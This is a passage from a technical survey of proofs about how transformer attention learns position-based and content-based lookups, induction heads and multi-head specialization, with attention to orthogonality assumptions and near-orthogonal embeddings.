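The growth of $C$ has two stages. In the first, the named positions reach half of the attention, which requires $C = \log\frac{T-q}{q}$, or 4.2 in the example, and takes at most order $T^2 \log T/\eta$ steps. In the second, $C$ grows ever more slowly, and this stage accounts for the $1/\epsilon$ in the theorem. Setting $\alpha = \alpha^*$ in the $C$ equation shows that late in training the increments shrink in proportion to $e^{-2C}$. Each further unit of $C$ then takes about $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as many steps as the one before, so $C$ grows like $\frac12 \log t$ and the loss falls like $1/t$. $C$ has no finite limit, but the direction of $A$ is fixed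 from its first nonzero update and is also the max-margin direction for this task.

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* proves that the $1/t$ rate is tight in a close variant. In this variant, the $q$ target positions are the same in every sequence and are not given in the query, so the model has to learn them during training. The position vectors are again orthogonal, and three numbers describe the weights. The excess loss after $t$ steps lies between two constant multiples of $qT^4/(\eta t)$. Part of the $T^4$ factor arises because the logits are divided by $\sqrt T$, so the weights must grow larger before attention is sharp.

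### What keeps the weights in this form

The lemma's proof is by induction. It assumes that the weights have the stated form at step $t$, computes the gradient, and checks that the gradient has the same form. Different assumptions remove different blocks of $A$.

The block rows that multiply the query's token have zero gradient because Wang and colleagues set that token to zero. The block that links the query's positions to the tokens at the keys has zero gradient as long as the logits depend only on positions. Each term of this gradient then contains a product of three token vectors. Flipping the sign of every token reverses the sign of the product but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the average is zero. For $V$, the off-diagonal entries vanish because different token coordinates are independent with mean zero. None of these steps uses a property of the position vectors.

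Orthogonality enters in the position–position block. Its gradient contains the factor

$$p_y^\top p_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \in y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so a training query changes the scores only for the positions that it names. All sets $y$ are equally likely, so by the symmetry argument of the previous section the averaged gradient is a multiple of $I_T - \frac1T\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$.

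Suppose that positions 1 and 2 have inner product 0.1 and all other pairs remain orthogonal. By the Gram-matrix formula, when a query names positions 1, 2 and 3, the first nonzero update to $A$ gives positions 1 and 2 a larger lead over the unnamed positions than it gives position 3. Their lead is about $(1 + 0.1)^2 = 1.21$ times as large, because each also gains score from its overlap with the other. If $A$ kept growing in this direction until position 3 had a lead of 10, positions 1 and 2 would each receive 47% of the attention and position 3 only 6%. The output would be close to an average of two tokens instead of three.

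The loss penalizes this, so later updates would counteract it. If the position vectors are linearly independent, there is still a matrix that gives all three positions equal scores. But training would have to change the direction of $A$ to approach that matrix, so the lemma that the direction never changes would be false. The time bound would then need a new proof, because it depends on the two equations that follow from the lemma.

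The query is also greatly simplified. The vector $p_y$ already contains the position vectors that the head should match, in the same coordinates as the keys. *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification* (2025) calls this encoding "somewhat impractical", but acknowledges that varying targets are more general than the fixed targets in its own setting. The head in Wang and colleagues' task learns to compare the query with the keys and copy the tokens where they match, but it does not learn which positions are relevant.

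Concentrating on a few blocks of the weights seems to matter less. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* also reports training the full matrices in the variant with fixed targets, and almost all the substantial changes occurred in the position–position block of $A$ and the token block of $V$.

### In-context regression as a lookup

Huang and colleagues study in-context learning, in which a trained model solves a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Each prompt has its own hidden vector $w$, with mean zero and identity covariance. The prompt contains $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $\langle w, x_i\rangle$, followed by a query input whose label the model must predict. Every input is one of $K$ orthonormal feature vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and feature $k$ occurs with frequency $f_k$.

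This is formally linear regression, but the orthonormal features turn it into a lookup. The labels of two different features have covariance $v_k^\top v_m = 0$, so an example with another feature carries no useful information about the query's label. An example with the same feature has the same label as the query, since there is no noise. The best rule is therefore to find earlier copies of the query's feature and return their label.

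The rule that attention learns depends on the inputs. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies Gaussian inputs, where exact copies essentially never occur. When the variance differs between directions, the trained attention heads implement gradient descent on the examples with preconditioning, which rescales the directions.

Huang and colleagues hold more of the model fixed than Wang and colleagues do. Huang and colleagues' model has no position vectors. Its value matrix is fixed and passes on the label with weight 1, and the labels don't affect the logits. The only part that trains is the block of the key–query matrix that compares inputs with inputs, which starts at zero. They justify these restrictions by showing that the restricted model's best loss is exponentially small in a power of $K$, so a larger model could do almost no better. However, an unrestricted model could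 still train along a different path.

Write $A$ for the trained block and $\pi_m$ for the total attention on examples with feature $m$. Two kinds of score matter when the query is $v_k$:

$$a_k = v_k^\top A\, v_k \quad\text{(its own feature)}, \qquad b_{k,n} = v_k^\top A\, v_n \quad\text{(another feature } n\text{)}.$$

Let $\mathbf 1_k$ be 1 if the query is $v_k$ and 0 otherwise. Each gradient step changes the scores by

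$$\Delta a_k = \eta\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1_k\, \pi_k \Big((1-\pi_k)^2 + \sum_{m\neq k}\pi_m^2\Big)\Big],$$

$$\Delta b_{k,n} = \eta\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1_k\, \pi_n \Big(\sum_{m\neq k}\pi_m^2 - \pi_n - \pi_k(1-\pi_k)\Big)\Big].$$

The right side of the first equation is never negative, so $a_k$ never falls. The scores $b_{k,n}$ can move either way.

These equations depend on the features being orthonormal. The gradient from each prompt contains the factor $x_{\text{query}}^\top v_k$, which is then zero unless the query is $v_k$. This is where $\mathbf 1_k$ comes from. Training on a prompt with query $v_k$ therefore doesn't change the scores for other queries. Orthogonality also removes the corresponding cross terms between keys and turns the squared error into the sum of squares $(1-\pi_k)^2 + \sum_{m \ne k}\pi_m^2$.

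### Balanced and rare features

In the balanced case, every frequency $f_k$ is of order $1/K$. The theorem requires the prompt length $N$ to be at least a suitable power of $K$, and $\log(1/\epsilon)$ to be small compared with a power of $\log K$. The loss is then within $\epsilon$ of its minimum after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{K^2 \log K}{\eta} + \frac{K \log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})}{\epsilon\,\eta}\right)$$

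steps. For a query $v_k$, the head also puts nearly all its attention on copies of $v_k$, with $(1-\pi_k)^2 \le O(\epsilon)$, except on a tiny fraction of prompts. The minimum itself is slightly above zero because a prompt may happen to contain no copy.

The two terms of the bound correspond to two phases. If all features are equally frequent and the prompt is long, attention starts at $1/K$ for each of them. Inserting this into the update equations gives

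$$\Delta a_k = \eta\,\frac{K-1}{K^3}, \qquad \Delta b_{k,n} = -\,\eta\,\frac{1}{K^3} .$$

With 100 features, the score for the right feature rises 99 times as fast as each wrong score falls. During the first phase, more attention on the right feature makes the updates larger, so its score rises faster and faster until $\pi_k$ is a constant fraction. In the second phase, the updates shrink as the remaining error shrinks.

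The imbalanced case has one common feature, $v_1$, with a frequency that does not shrink as $K$ grows, while all the others have frequency of order $1/K$. Queries for $v_1$ are easy. Uniform attention already puts a constant fraction on copies of $v_1$, so training goes straight to the convergence phase and needs only order $\log(\epsilon^{-1/2})/(\eta\epsilon)$ steps. For a rare query $v_k$, Huang and colleagues prove a sequence of four phases:

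| Phase | Main change | Steps, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
| I | $b_{k,1}$ falls to about $-0.49 \log K$ | $K^{1.98}\log K/\eta$ |
| II | $a_k$ rises to $0.5 \log K$ | $K^{2}\log K/\eta$ |
| III | $a_k$ rises to $\log K$ | $K^{1.5}\log K/\eta$ |
| IV | $\pi_k$ approaches 1 | $K\log(K\epsilon^{-1/2})/(\eta\epsilon)$ |

So the head learns to ignore the common feature before it learns to attend to the rare one. Suppose there are 100 features, where $v_1$ makes up half of all inputs and the other 99 share the rest equally. In a long prompt, $b_{k,1}$ initially falls about 20 times as fast as $a_k$ rises.

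The order switches because the update to $b_{k,1}$ is roughly proportional to $\pi_1^2/K$, while the update to $a_k$ is of order $1/K^2$. The two are equal once $\pi_1$ has dropped to about $1/\sqrt K$, which happens at $b_{k,1} \approx -\frac12 \log K$. From then on, $a_k$ changes faster than $b_{k,1}$. Rare features reach the same accuracy as the common one but take longer to do so.

This order depends heavily on exact orthogonality. In the example with 100 features, let one rare feature $v_k$ have inner product 0.02 with $v_1$, and keep all other pairs orthogonal. Queries for $v_1$ now also change the scores for $v_k$. Each change is 2% as large as the change to $a_1$, but queries for $v_1$ are 99 times as common as queries for $v_k$, and they push the score for $v_1$ upward. By the Gram-matrix formula, $b_{k,1}$ then initially rises about as fast as it would otherwise fall. An overlap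 of about 0.01, the ratio of the two frequencies, is enough to cancel the fall.

In this example the head first learns to attend to the wrong feature, and phase I runs backwards. The lookup rule remains a good solution because a copy of $v_k$ still has exactly the right label. Training may well reach that solution eventually, but the proof no longer shows that it does.

### The same comparison with different vectors

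Selecting by position and selecting by content turn out to be nearly the same operation. If Huang and colleagues' features are all equally frequent, symmetry leaves a single direction for the table of scores, $I_K - \frac1K \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, which is the matrix that Wang and colleagues find for positions. Let $c$ be its strength. In a long prompt with equally many copies of each feature, the attention on the right feature is

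$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-c}},$$

the formula for $s_+$ with $q = 1$ and $T = K$. Both heads learn to test whether a key's vector also occurs in the query. One applies the test to position vectors and the other to the inputs themselves.

*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (2026) finds the same structure, assuming that features occur equally often in each prompt. The scores for all wrong features stay equal during training, and the changes to the right score and the wrong scores sum to zero. The analysis extends the training features to an orthonormal basis of the whole space in order to follow later fine-tuning as well.

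The orthogonality assumption is easier to defend for positions, because a designer chooses the position vectors and can make them orthogonal by using $T$ dimensions. Feature vectors represent the content of the data, and in a language model the embeddings of related words are usually not orthogonal. Huang and colleagues' assumption is therefore partly a claim about the data, and adding dimensions cannot guarantee that it holds.

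In its final form, the lookup rule is less sensitive to overlap than sparse token selection is. It has a single correct feature, so the head only needs that feature's score to be the largest by a wide margin. Sparse token selection also needs $q$ scores to be equal, and at large $C$ a small relative difference between them becomes a large difference in attention.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) notes that earlier proofs for softmax attention relied on restrictive data assumptions or nonstandard optimizers. It takes a different approach to in-context regression, showing that softmax attention on a long prompt stays close to a linear counterpart with an infinitely long prompt. This extends training results for linear attention to softmax attention, but only for sufficiently long prompts.

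## Proofs that two-layer attention learns which earlier position matters

In the one-layer proofs above, the query already contains what the head should attend to, either a list of positions or a feature. Two layers allow a harder task, in which the network must learn from the data which earlier position each token depends on. Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent can learn this in a simplified network. Their main example is the induction head.

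### How an induction head works

Suppose a network reads "c a b d a" and has to predict the next token. The token a also occurred at position 2, where b followed it, so b is a reasonable guess. An induction head arrives at this guess in two steps:

- In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of the token there. Position 3 then holds its own token, b, and the stored token a.
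- In the second layer, the last position compares its own token, a, with the stored tokens. Only position 3 has a stored a, so the last position attends to it and outputs its token, b.

If the token a has occurred several times, the second layer attends to all of its successors and outputs their relative frequencies. The second step is a lookup by content, like the one in Huang and colleagues' proof. The first step is harder to analyze because the first layer's attention affects the loss only through how the second layer uses the stored tokens.

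### A task with hidden parents

Nichani and colleagues let a token depend on any one earlier position, not only the previous one. Each position $i$ has at most one parent $p(i)$ among the earlier positions, and the parents are the same in every sequence. Each sequence has its own Markov chain $\pi$, a table of the probabilities $\pi(s' \mid s)$ that token $s'$ follows token $s$. The token at position $i$ comes from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_{p(i)})$ if $i$ has a parent, and otherwise from the chain's stationary distribution $\mu$, the long-run frequencies of the tokens. The last token $s_T$ is uniformly random, and the network has to predict one more token drawn from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_T)$.

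The input never names the parents, so the network can infer them only from statistics across many sequences. If every parent is the preceding position, the solution is an induction head. If position 2 has parent 1, position 4 has parent 3 and so on, each sequence is a list of input–output pairs. In both cases, a good prediction counts what followed earlier copies of the last token:

$$\hat\pi(s' \mid s_T) = \frac{\#\{i : s_{p(i)} = s_T,\ s_i = s'\}}{\#\{i : s_{p(i)} = s_T\}} .$$

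The theorem concerns a reduced model with two trained matrices, $A_1$ for positions and $A_2$ for tokens:

$$f = X^\top\, \sigma\big(\sigma(A_1)\, X A_2^\top x_T\big) .$$

Here row $i$ of $X$ is the one-hot vector $x_i$ of the token at position $i$, and $\sigma$ is the softmax, with a causal mask in the first layer. The model is a disentangled transformer in which all other blocks of the attention matrices are zero and the output matrix is fixed at its ideal value. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, the full attention matrices have 900 and 3,600 entries, while the reduced model has 210 and 100 trainable entries.

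Training starts from $A_1 = 0$ and $A_2 = \beta_0 I$, with $\beta_0$ small but positive. (At $\beta_0 = 0$ the second layer would ignore the stored tokens, and $A_1$ would have zero gradient.) Stage 1 trains only $A_1$, and stage 2 trains only $A_2$. The proof also needs assumptions about how the data choose the chain:

- Every transition has probability above $\gamma/S$, for some constant $\gamma > 0$.
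- The next token depends noticeably on the current one.
- Relabelling the tokens does not change the distribution of chains.
- Averaged over all chains, every transition has probability $1/S$.

Theorem 1 then states that, for sufficiently long sequences and suitable step sizes and stage lengths, the final loss satisfies

$$L - L^* \le O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T_{\text{eff}}^{\,c\gamma}}\right),$$

where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $c$ is a constant. The effective length $T_{\text{eff}}$ is $T$ divided by the largest number of endpoints in any one tree of the parent graph. For an unbranched chain, it is simply $T$. The same theorem contains the guarantee that each position with a parent gives it nearly all its first-layer attention.

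This bound improves with sequence length because the network estimates $\pi$ afresh from each input. A second theorem extends the guarantee to any new chain that satisfies the lower bound on transitions, even if it doesn't resemble the chains in training.

### The gradient as a measure of dependence

While $\beta_0$ is tiny, the second layer attends almost uniformly, so the network predicts each token with its overall frequency in the sequence. Now let position $i$ attend slightly more to an earlier position $j$. Whenever $s_j$ equals the last token, the second layer gives slightly more weight to position $i$, and the network predicts $s_i$ with a slightly higher probability. This lowers the loss to the extent that $s_i$ is a likely successor of $s_j$. Averaging over the data gives each pair of positions a score,

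$$g_{ij} = \mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\pi(s'\mid s)}{\mu(s')}\, P(s_j = s,\ s_i = s')\right] - 1 .$$

Writing $w_{ij}$ for the first-layer attention weights, each step of stage 1 changes the logits by

$$\Delta A_{1,ij} \approx \frac{\eta\,\beta_0}{S\,T}\; w_{ij}\Big(g_{ij} - \sum_k w_{ik}\, g_{ik}\Big) .$$

A logit therefore rises if its score is above the attention-weighted average for its row. If $j$ is the parent, then $P(s_j = s, s_i = s') = \mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)$, and $g_{ij}$ equals the $\chi^2$ mutual information between the two tokens, given the chain. For two random variables $Y$ and $Z$, this quantity is

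$$I_{\chi^2}(Y; Z) = \sum_{y,z} \frac{P(y,z)^2}{P(y)\,P(z)} - 1 ,$$

which is zero exactly when they are independent.

For any earlier position $j$ other than the parent, $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of the mutual information between $s_i$ and its parent's token and the mutual information between $s_i$ and $s_j$. Once the parent's token is known, $s_j$ carries no further information about $s_i$. The data processing inequality then implies that $s_i$ depends less on $s_j$ than on the parent's token, so the parent has the highest score. Nichani and colleagues show that this score exceeds every other by at least $\gamma^3/(2S)$.

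To illustrate the scores, suppose there are two tokens and every position's parent is the one before it. Half of the sequences use a chain that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9, and the other half use one that repeats it with probability 0.1.

| Position $j$ | Mutual information with $s_i$ | Score $g_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ itself | 1.00 | 0 |
| $i-1$ (the parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
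| $i-2$ | 0.41 | 0 |
| $i-3$ | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The score equals the mutual information only at the parent. The causal mask also allows position $i$ to attend to itself, and that position has more mutual information with $s_i$ than the parent does. Its score is zero because of the assumption that every transition has average probability $1/S$. If all sequences used the repeating chain, which violates that assumption, the score for $i$ itself would be 0.8. The first layer would then begin by attending to the current position, since "a is followed by a" would usually be a good guess.

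The argument compares the gradients of individual logits, which one-hot position vectors keep separate. If the position vectors were correlated, the parent would still have the highest score, but its logit might not grow fastest, so this step can fail.

With one-hot vectors, the parent's logit stays the largest throughout stage 1. Positions without a parent have scores of zero, and most of them keep attending almost evenly to everything before them. The stage takes on the order of $T^2 \log T/(\eta\beta_0)$ steps. With the largest $\beta_0$ the proof allows, which is of order $T_{\text{eff}}^{-3/2}$, this is about $T^{3.5}\log T/\eta$ steps for an unbranched chain.

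In stage 2, symmetry between the tokens reduces $A_2$ to a single growing number $\beta$. A position whose stored token matches the last token receives $e^\beta$ times as much attention as one whose stored token doesn't. The proof follows $\beta$ until $e^\beta$ reaches the order of $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$, up to logarithmic factors. For an effective length of a million, $T_{\text{eff}}^{1/12}$ is only 3.2, before constants, so the guarantee of a small loss applies to extremely long sequences.

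Experiments with short sequences worked much better than this suggests. Nichani and colleagues trained full disentangled transformers, with all blocks free, on 20 random parent graphs with 20 positions and 3 tokens. On average, 84% of the first-layer attention from positions with a parent went to that parent.

### An invariant set for many tasks

Nichani and colleagues train one layer at a time and fix most of the weights. Musat and colleagues train the key–query matrices of all layers and the output matrix together, and their theorem covers a whole class of tasks in which the input is a list of short blocks of tokens and the network has to complete the last block. Examples include recalling the partner of a token from earlier pairs and chaining several such lookups.

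The theorem concerns the population gradient and makes six assumptions:

- The common tokens form fixed pairs of partners, and the pairs are interchangeable.
- Each block has a random position offset, as if an unknown amount of irrelevant text separated the blocks.
- Rare tokens receive new random embeddings in every sequence, so the network cannot memorize them.
- The token and position embeddings are orthonormal.
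- The query and key matrices train as one merged matrix.
- The value maps do not train. Each copies its input at full length into a subspace orthogonal to everything already stored.

The orthogonality assumption still allows position vectors to overlap. Each position vector is sinusoidal, so it combines a few pairs of basis vectors, one pair for each frequency. Only these basis vectors have to be orthogonal to one another and to the token vectors. Shifting all positions by the same amount rotates their vectors and preserves every overlap. The proof relies on this symmetry, so it works even when position vectors overlap.

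The formal assumption about token embeddings is inconsistent. It requires the common-token vectors to be mutually orthogonal, have equal length and sum to zero, but nonzero orthogonal vectors cannot sum to zero, since the inner product of the sum with any one of them is that vector's squared length. The proof uses the zero sum to exclude a matrix of ones from the description of the weights, and Musat and colleagues note that the result is only approximate without this condition. Vectors of equal length do sum to zero if every pair has the same slightly negative cosine ($-1/15$ for 16 tokens). Relabelling the tokens also preserves these cosines, so replacing the orthogonal vectors with such a set would probably repair the proof.

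Under these assumptions, a few basis matrices are enough to describe the weights. For blocks of two tokens, there are four elementary ones:

| Basis matrix | What a query with token a at position $i$ looks for |
|---|---|
| $I^{(t)}$ | the same token, a |
| $C$ | the partner of a |
| $I^{(p)}$ | the same position, $i$ |
| $M$ | one position back, $i-1$ |

In a network with two layers and one head each, the first layer's key–query matrix is a combination of these four. After the first layer, each position holds its original vectors and, in a separate subspace, the vectors the head copied. The second layer can use either kind for the query and either kind for the key, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 4 = 16$ basis matrices. The output matrix can read a token from four subspaces and return either the token or its partner, which adds 8. The set of all such weights therefore has $4 + 16 + 8 = 28$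 dimensions. In the network of width 128 that Musat and colleagues trained, the same three matrices have 49,152 entries in total.

If the weights lie in this set, the expected gradient does too, so population gradient descent never leaves it. The proof extends the symmetry argument for the training equations to several layers. Relabelling the tokens while preserving the pairs, or shifting all offsets, changes neither the data distribution nor the attention scores. The expected gradient therefore has the same symmetries, and only the listed matrices have them.

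The theorem proves that if training starts in the set, it stays there. This covers training from zero weights, which belong to the set. Random initial weights generally lie outside it. Experiments suggest that training then moves toward the set, but the theorem does not prove this. Musat and colleagues only sketch how to extend the result to trained value maps.

### Competing circuits

Musat and colleagues trained the two-layer network on sequences of four token pairs and a query, with 16 common and 64 rare tokens. Only four of the 28 coefficients grew appreciably. Three of them, one in each layer and one in the output matrix, form an induction head. The fourth maps a common token directly to its memorized partner.

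To test this interpretation, they removed all other weights from the trained network. With only the three induction directions, the network was 75% accurate on pairs it had to read from the context, compared with 77% with all its weights. Dropping any one of the three reduced this accuracy to 5% or less. With only the memorizing direction, the network was 99% accurate on memorized pairs and 1% accurate on the others.

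Memorization can slow the growth of the induction head because it already solves some of the training examples. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with a rare token, and $f_v$ the share of common queries whose partner in the context differs from the memorized one. Once memorization is complete, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks by the factor

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v ,$$

which is the share of examples that memorization does not solve. If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19. Musat and colleagues prove this in the limit of a large vocabulary and strong memorization, assuming that the memorized partner does not also appear elsewhere in the context. A companion theorem states that repeating the relevant pair $b$ times in the context multiplies the gradient by $b$, as long as irrelevant blocks greatly outnumber the repetitions.

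A model with three layers and one head per layer can form an induction head in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Over several thousand runs, Musat and colleagues varied how strongly layer 2 initially matches tokens stored by layer 1 and how strongly layer 3 initially matches tokens stored by layer 2. All other weights started at zero.

A strong initial match between layers 2 and 3 tended to produce the induction head in those layers. The other outcomes were less intuitive. A strong match between layers 1 and 2 helped the induction head form in layers 1 and 3, even though that head does not use the match. The induction head in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need strong matches both between layers 1 and 2 and between layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the last two circuits help each other because they share the first layer, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes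 with both.

The same count gives 100 directions for three layers, and after every step of these runs they projected the weights onto seven of them. The results therefore describe competition among the three circuits, and an unconstrained network might behave differently.

### Several heads that learn one position at a time

If each token has several parents, one first-layer head is no longer enough. Nichani and colleagues trained networks on tasks with two or three parents per token and found that each head learned to attend to one parent. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes how heads in a single attention layer learn to attend to different positions.

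In their task, the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions. A feature matrix $A_k^*$ determines the effect of group $k$, and a larger matrix has a stronger effect. They trained a transformer with three heads on three groups of four positions. After 60 steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. In a simplified version of the network, heads that started out identical learned only the first of these attention patterns.

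The proofs concern a regression version of the task with one position per group. The target and the model are

$$y^* = \sum_{k=1}^{h} A_k^*\, x_k + \text{noise}, \qquad y = \sum_{k=1}^{h} V_k \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_{k,i}\, x_i, \qquad w_k = \sigma(q_k),$$

where the vectors $x_i$ at different positions are uncorrelated and have identity covariance. Each head has a vector $q_k$ of $T$ freely trainable logits. The scores therefore depend on positions alone, and the logits train as they would with one-hot position vectors.

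The orthogonality assumption of Yüksel and colleagues concerns the feature matrices instead of the embeddings. It requires $\operatorname{tr}(A_i^{*\top} A_j^*) = 0$ for $i \neq j$, and the matrices must also have different norms $m_1 > m_2 > \dots > m_h$. These two assumptions determine the order of learning. From uniform attention and zero value matrices, each $V_k$ first moves toward the sum of all feature matrices. The pull on the logit for position $k$ is then proportional to

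$$\operatorname{tr}\Big(A_k^{*\top} \sum_j A_j^*\Big) = m_k^2 ,$$

so the position with the largest matrix attracts attention first. Without orthogonality, the order can change. Take norms of 2.5, 2.1 and 2.0, and let the second and third matrices have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The initial pulls are then about 6.3, 8.2 and 7.8, and the position with the largest matrix comes last.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that, when the feature matrices are orthogonal, identical heads that initially favor position 1 all converge to that position, and each value matrix approaches $A_1^*/h$. Heads that start nearly identical follow the same path for a limited time, which grows logarithmically as the initial difference between them shrinks.

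In the next phase, one head shifts its attention from position 1 to position 2, while the others stay on position 1. As the shifting head's value matrix picks up a new feature, the head still attends partly to position 1, and the other heads learn the negative of that feature to cancel the error. Under conditions on the shifting head's starting point, its attention converges to position 2 and its value matrix to $A_2^*$. This theorem treats the other heads as adjusting instantly, which is an approximation, and assumes that the shifting head does not return to position 1. The same argument covers later positions in order of norm. However, each phase has its own assumed starting point, so the theorems do not follow a single training run from beginning to end.

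### Which mixed blocks are proved to stay zero

A rule that selects by position needs no link between tokens and positions in the attention scores. The three results exclude such links in different ways:

- Nichani and colleagues set the token–position and position–token blocks to zero by design in both layers, and prove nothing about how these blocks would train. In experiments with all blocks free, the blocks stayed small.
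- Musat and colleagues set none of these blocks to zero by design. They prove that all of them stay zero, in every layer and in the output matrix, if training starts in the invariant set.
- Yüksel and colleagues exclude tokens from the scores of their regression model, so both mixed blocks are absent by design and there is nothing to prove about them.

Musat and colleagues' proof for these blocks resembles Wang and colleagues' sign argument, with positions in place of tokens. Shifting every offset by half a turn reverses the sign of all position vectors and leaves the data distribution unchanged. In the logits, only the mixed terms change sign. The loss therefore stays the same if all mixed blocks change sign together, so its gradient with respect to them is zero when they are zero. Mixed blocks that start at zero thus stay at zero under gradient training. This does not show that the loss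 has a minimum there, and small nonzero values could in principle grow.

If both of the first layer's mixed blocks could train in Nichani and colleagues' task, symmetry would keep only the position–token block at zero. Relabelling the tokens does not change the data distribution, so the gradient of each mixed block is the same for every token. In the position–token block, such an update would add the same amount to a query's score for every key. This does not change the softmax output, so the gradient is zero.

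In the token–position block, the change can still differ between key positions. When the sequence consists of input–output pairs, only odd positions are parents, and training from the theorem's starting point begins to raise every query token's score for those positions. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, these scores rise about 5% to 10% as fast as the position–position entries for the true parents. This is consistent with the small blocks in the experiments, but the reduced model still leaves out a small part of the training. The random offsets in Musat and colleagues' tasks remove this effect because no absolute position is more useful than another.

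## Nearly orthogonal vectors in fewer dimensions

The proofs so far mostly give each token or position its own dimension. Vectors with small overlaps can share dimensions, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space have small overlaps. This is easiest to use in a convergence proof if the model redraws its random vectors during training, because the overlaps then average out. If the vectors stay fixed, the overlaps are the same at every step and their effects can accumulate.

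### How small the overlaps can be

Draw two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. Their inner product has mean zero and variance $1/d$, so a typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt d$. The probability that it exceeds $\delta$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\delta^2/2}$. Summing this over all pairs shows that $n$ vectors with overlap at most $\delta$ exist whenever

$$d \ge \frac{4 \log n}{\delta^2} .$$

The number of vectors that fit therefore grows exponentially with $d$. However, because the formula depends on $\delta^2$, it saves dimensions only when there are many positions. With $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives 2,119 dimensions for 200 positions, while one-hot vectors need 200. It gives fewer dimensions than one-hot vectors only above about 3,200 positions.

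The Welch bound gives a limit in the other direction. For any $n > d$ unit vectors, the Gram matrix $\Gamma$ has trace $n$ and at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this. The other $n(n-1)$ entries share the rest, which forces

$$\max_{i \ne j} |u_i^\top u_j| \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}} .$$

For $n$ much larger than $d$, the right side is close to $1/\sqrt d$. With the vocabulary and width of the gpt-oss models, the right side is 0.0185. Random vectors of that width have a typical overlap of 0.0186, so no design could do noticeably better on average. A careful design could still reduce the largest overlap, which would be about 0.12 for random vectors.

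By the same argument, a vector's squared overlaps with all the others sum to at least $n/d - 1$ on average. For gpt-oss this is about 69, compared with 1 for a vector's product with itself, so individually tiny overlaps can add up to a large effect.

Some proofs need to control sums of vectors as well as pairs. Under the restricted isometry property with constant $\delta$, small groups of vectors behave almost like an orthonormal set. The squared length of any linear combination of up to $q$ vectors is between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$ times what it would be if the vectors were orthonormal. Linear combinations of two disjoint groups, with up to $q$ and $2q$ vectors, have an inner product of at most $\delta$ times the product of the lengths of their coefficient vectors.

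If every pair of vectors has overlap at most $\mu$, the property holds with constant $\sqrt2\, q\mu$. Establishing the property this way for random vectors would require on the order of $q^2 \log n/\delta^2$ dimensions. Wang and colleagues use a direct argument from earlier work for random sign vectors, which requires only on the order of $q \log n/\delta^2$ dimensions.

### Interference between stored pairs

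The noise in an associative memory, the view of weight matrices that Bietti and colleagues take in *Birth of a Transformer*, grows with the number of stored pairs. If $W = \sum_j v_j u_j^\top$ stores $N$ pairs of random unit vectors, looking up $u_i$ gives

$$W u_i = v_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (u_j^\top u_i)\, v_j .$$

The expected squared length of the noise is $(N-1)/d$. Once there are more pairs than dimensions, the noise is usually longer than the signal.

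The lookup can still succeed, because the network only has to find the stored output that matches $W u_i$ best. The right output $v_i$ scores 1, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt N/d$. Each wrong output scores 0 on average, with a variance of about $2/d + N/d^2$. In 1,000 dimensions this gives:

| Stored pairs | Typical length of the noise | Standard deviation of a wrong score | Expected largest wrong score |
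|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.40 |

The matrix can therefore store 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, but at 100,000 pairs some wrong output usually scores higher than the right one. The number of pairs it can store grows like $d^2/\log N$.

Gradient descent stores pairs with unequal strengths $c_j$. For large $N$, the standard deviation of the scores is then roughly $\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}/d$, and a rare pair with a small $c_i$ can be too weak to distinguish from the noise from common pairs. This is the random-vector version of the rare-feature problem in Huang and colleagues' task, where a small overlap with one common feature reversed the initial direction of learning.

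These calculations assume that the strengths don't depend on the random vectors, which is reasonable for the first gradient step. After that step, the weights contain noise from the overlaps and the next gradient depends on those weights, so the noise terms are no longer independent. Proofs that cover only a few steps have less of this dependence to control. According to Muşat and colleagues, Bietti and colleagues show that an induction head can emerge after three gradient steps.

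### Overlap and softmax attention

In sparse token selection with one-hot positions, the query is the sum of the $q$ named position vectors. If the vectors overlap, this sum can give the named positions unequal scores. For $q = 3$ and pairwise overlaps of at most 0.1 in magnitude, the scores of two named positions can differ by up to 0.2. At strength $C = 5$, a difference of 0.2 gives one position $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as much attention as the other, although the correct output weights them equally.

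Wang and colleagues avoid this by changing the query. Let the columns of $P_y$ be the named position vectors, each with $m$ coordinates. The query becomes

$$p_y = P_y\,(P_y^\top P_y)^{-1}\, \mathbf 1 ,$$

which has an inner product of exactly 1 with every named position. Under the restricted isometry property, its inner product with any other position is at most $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ in size.

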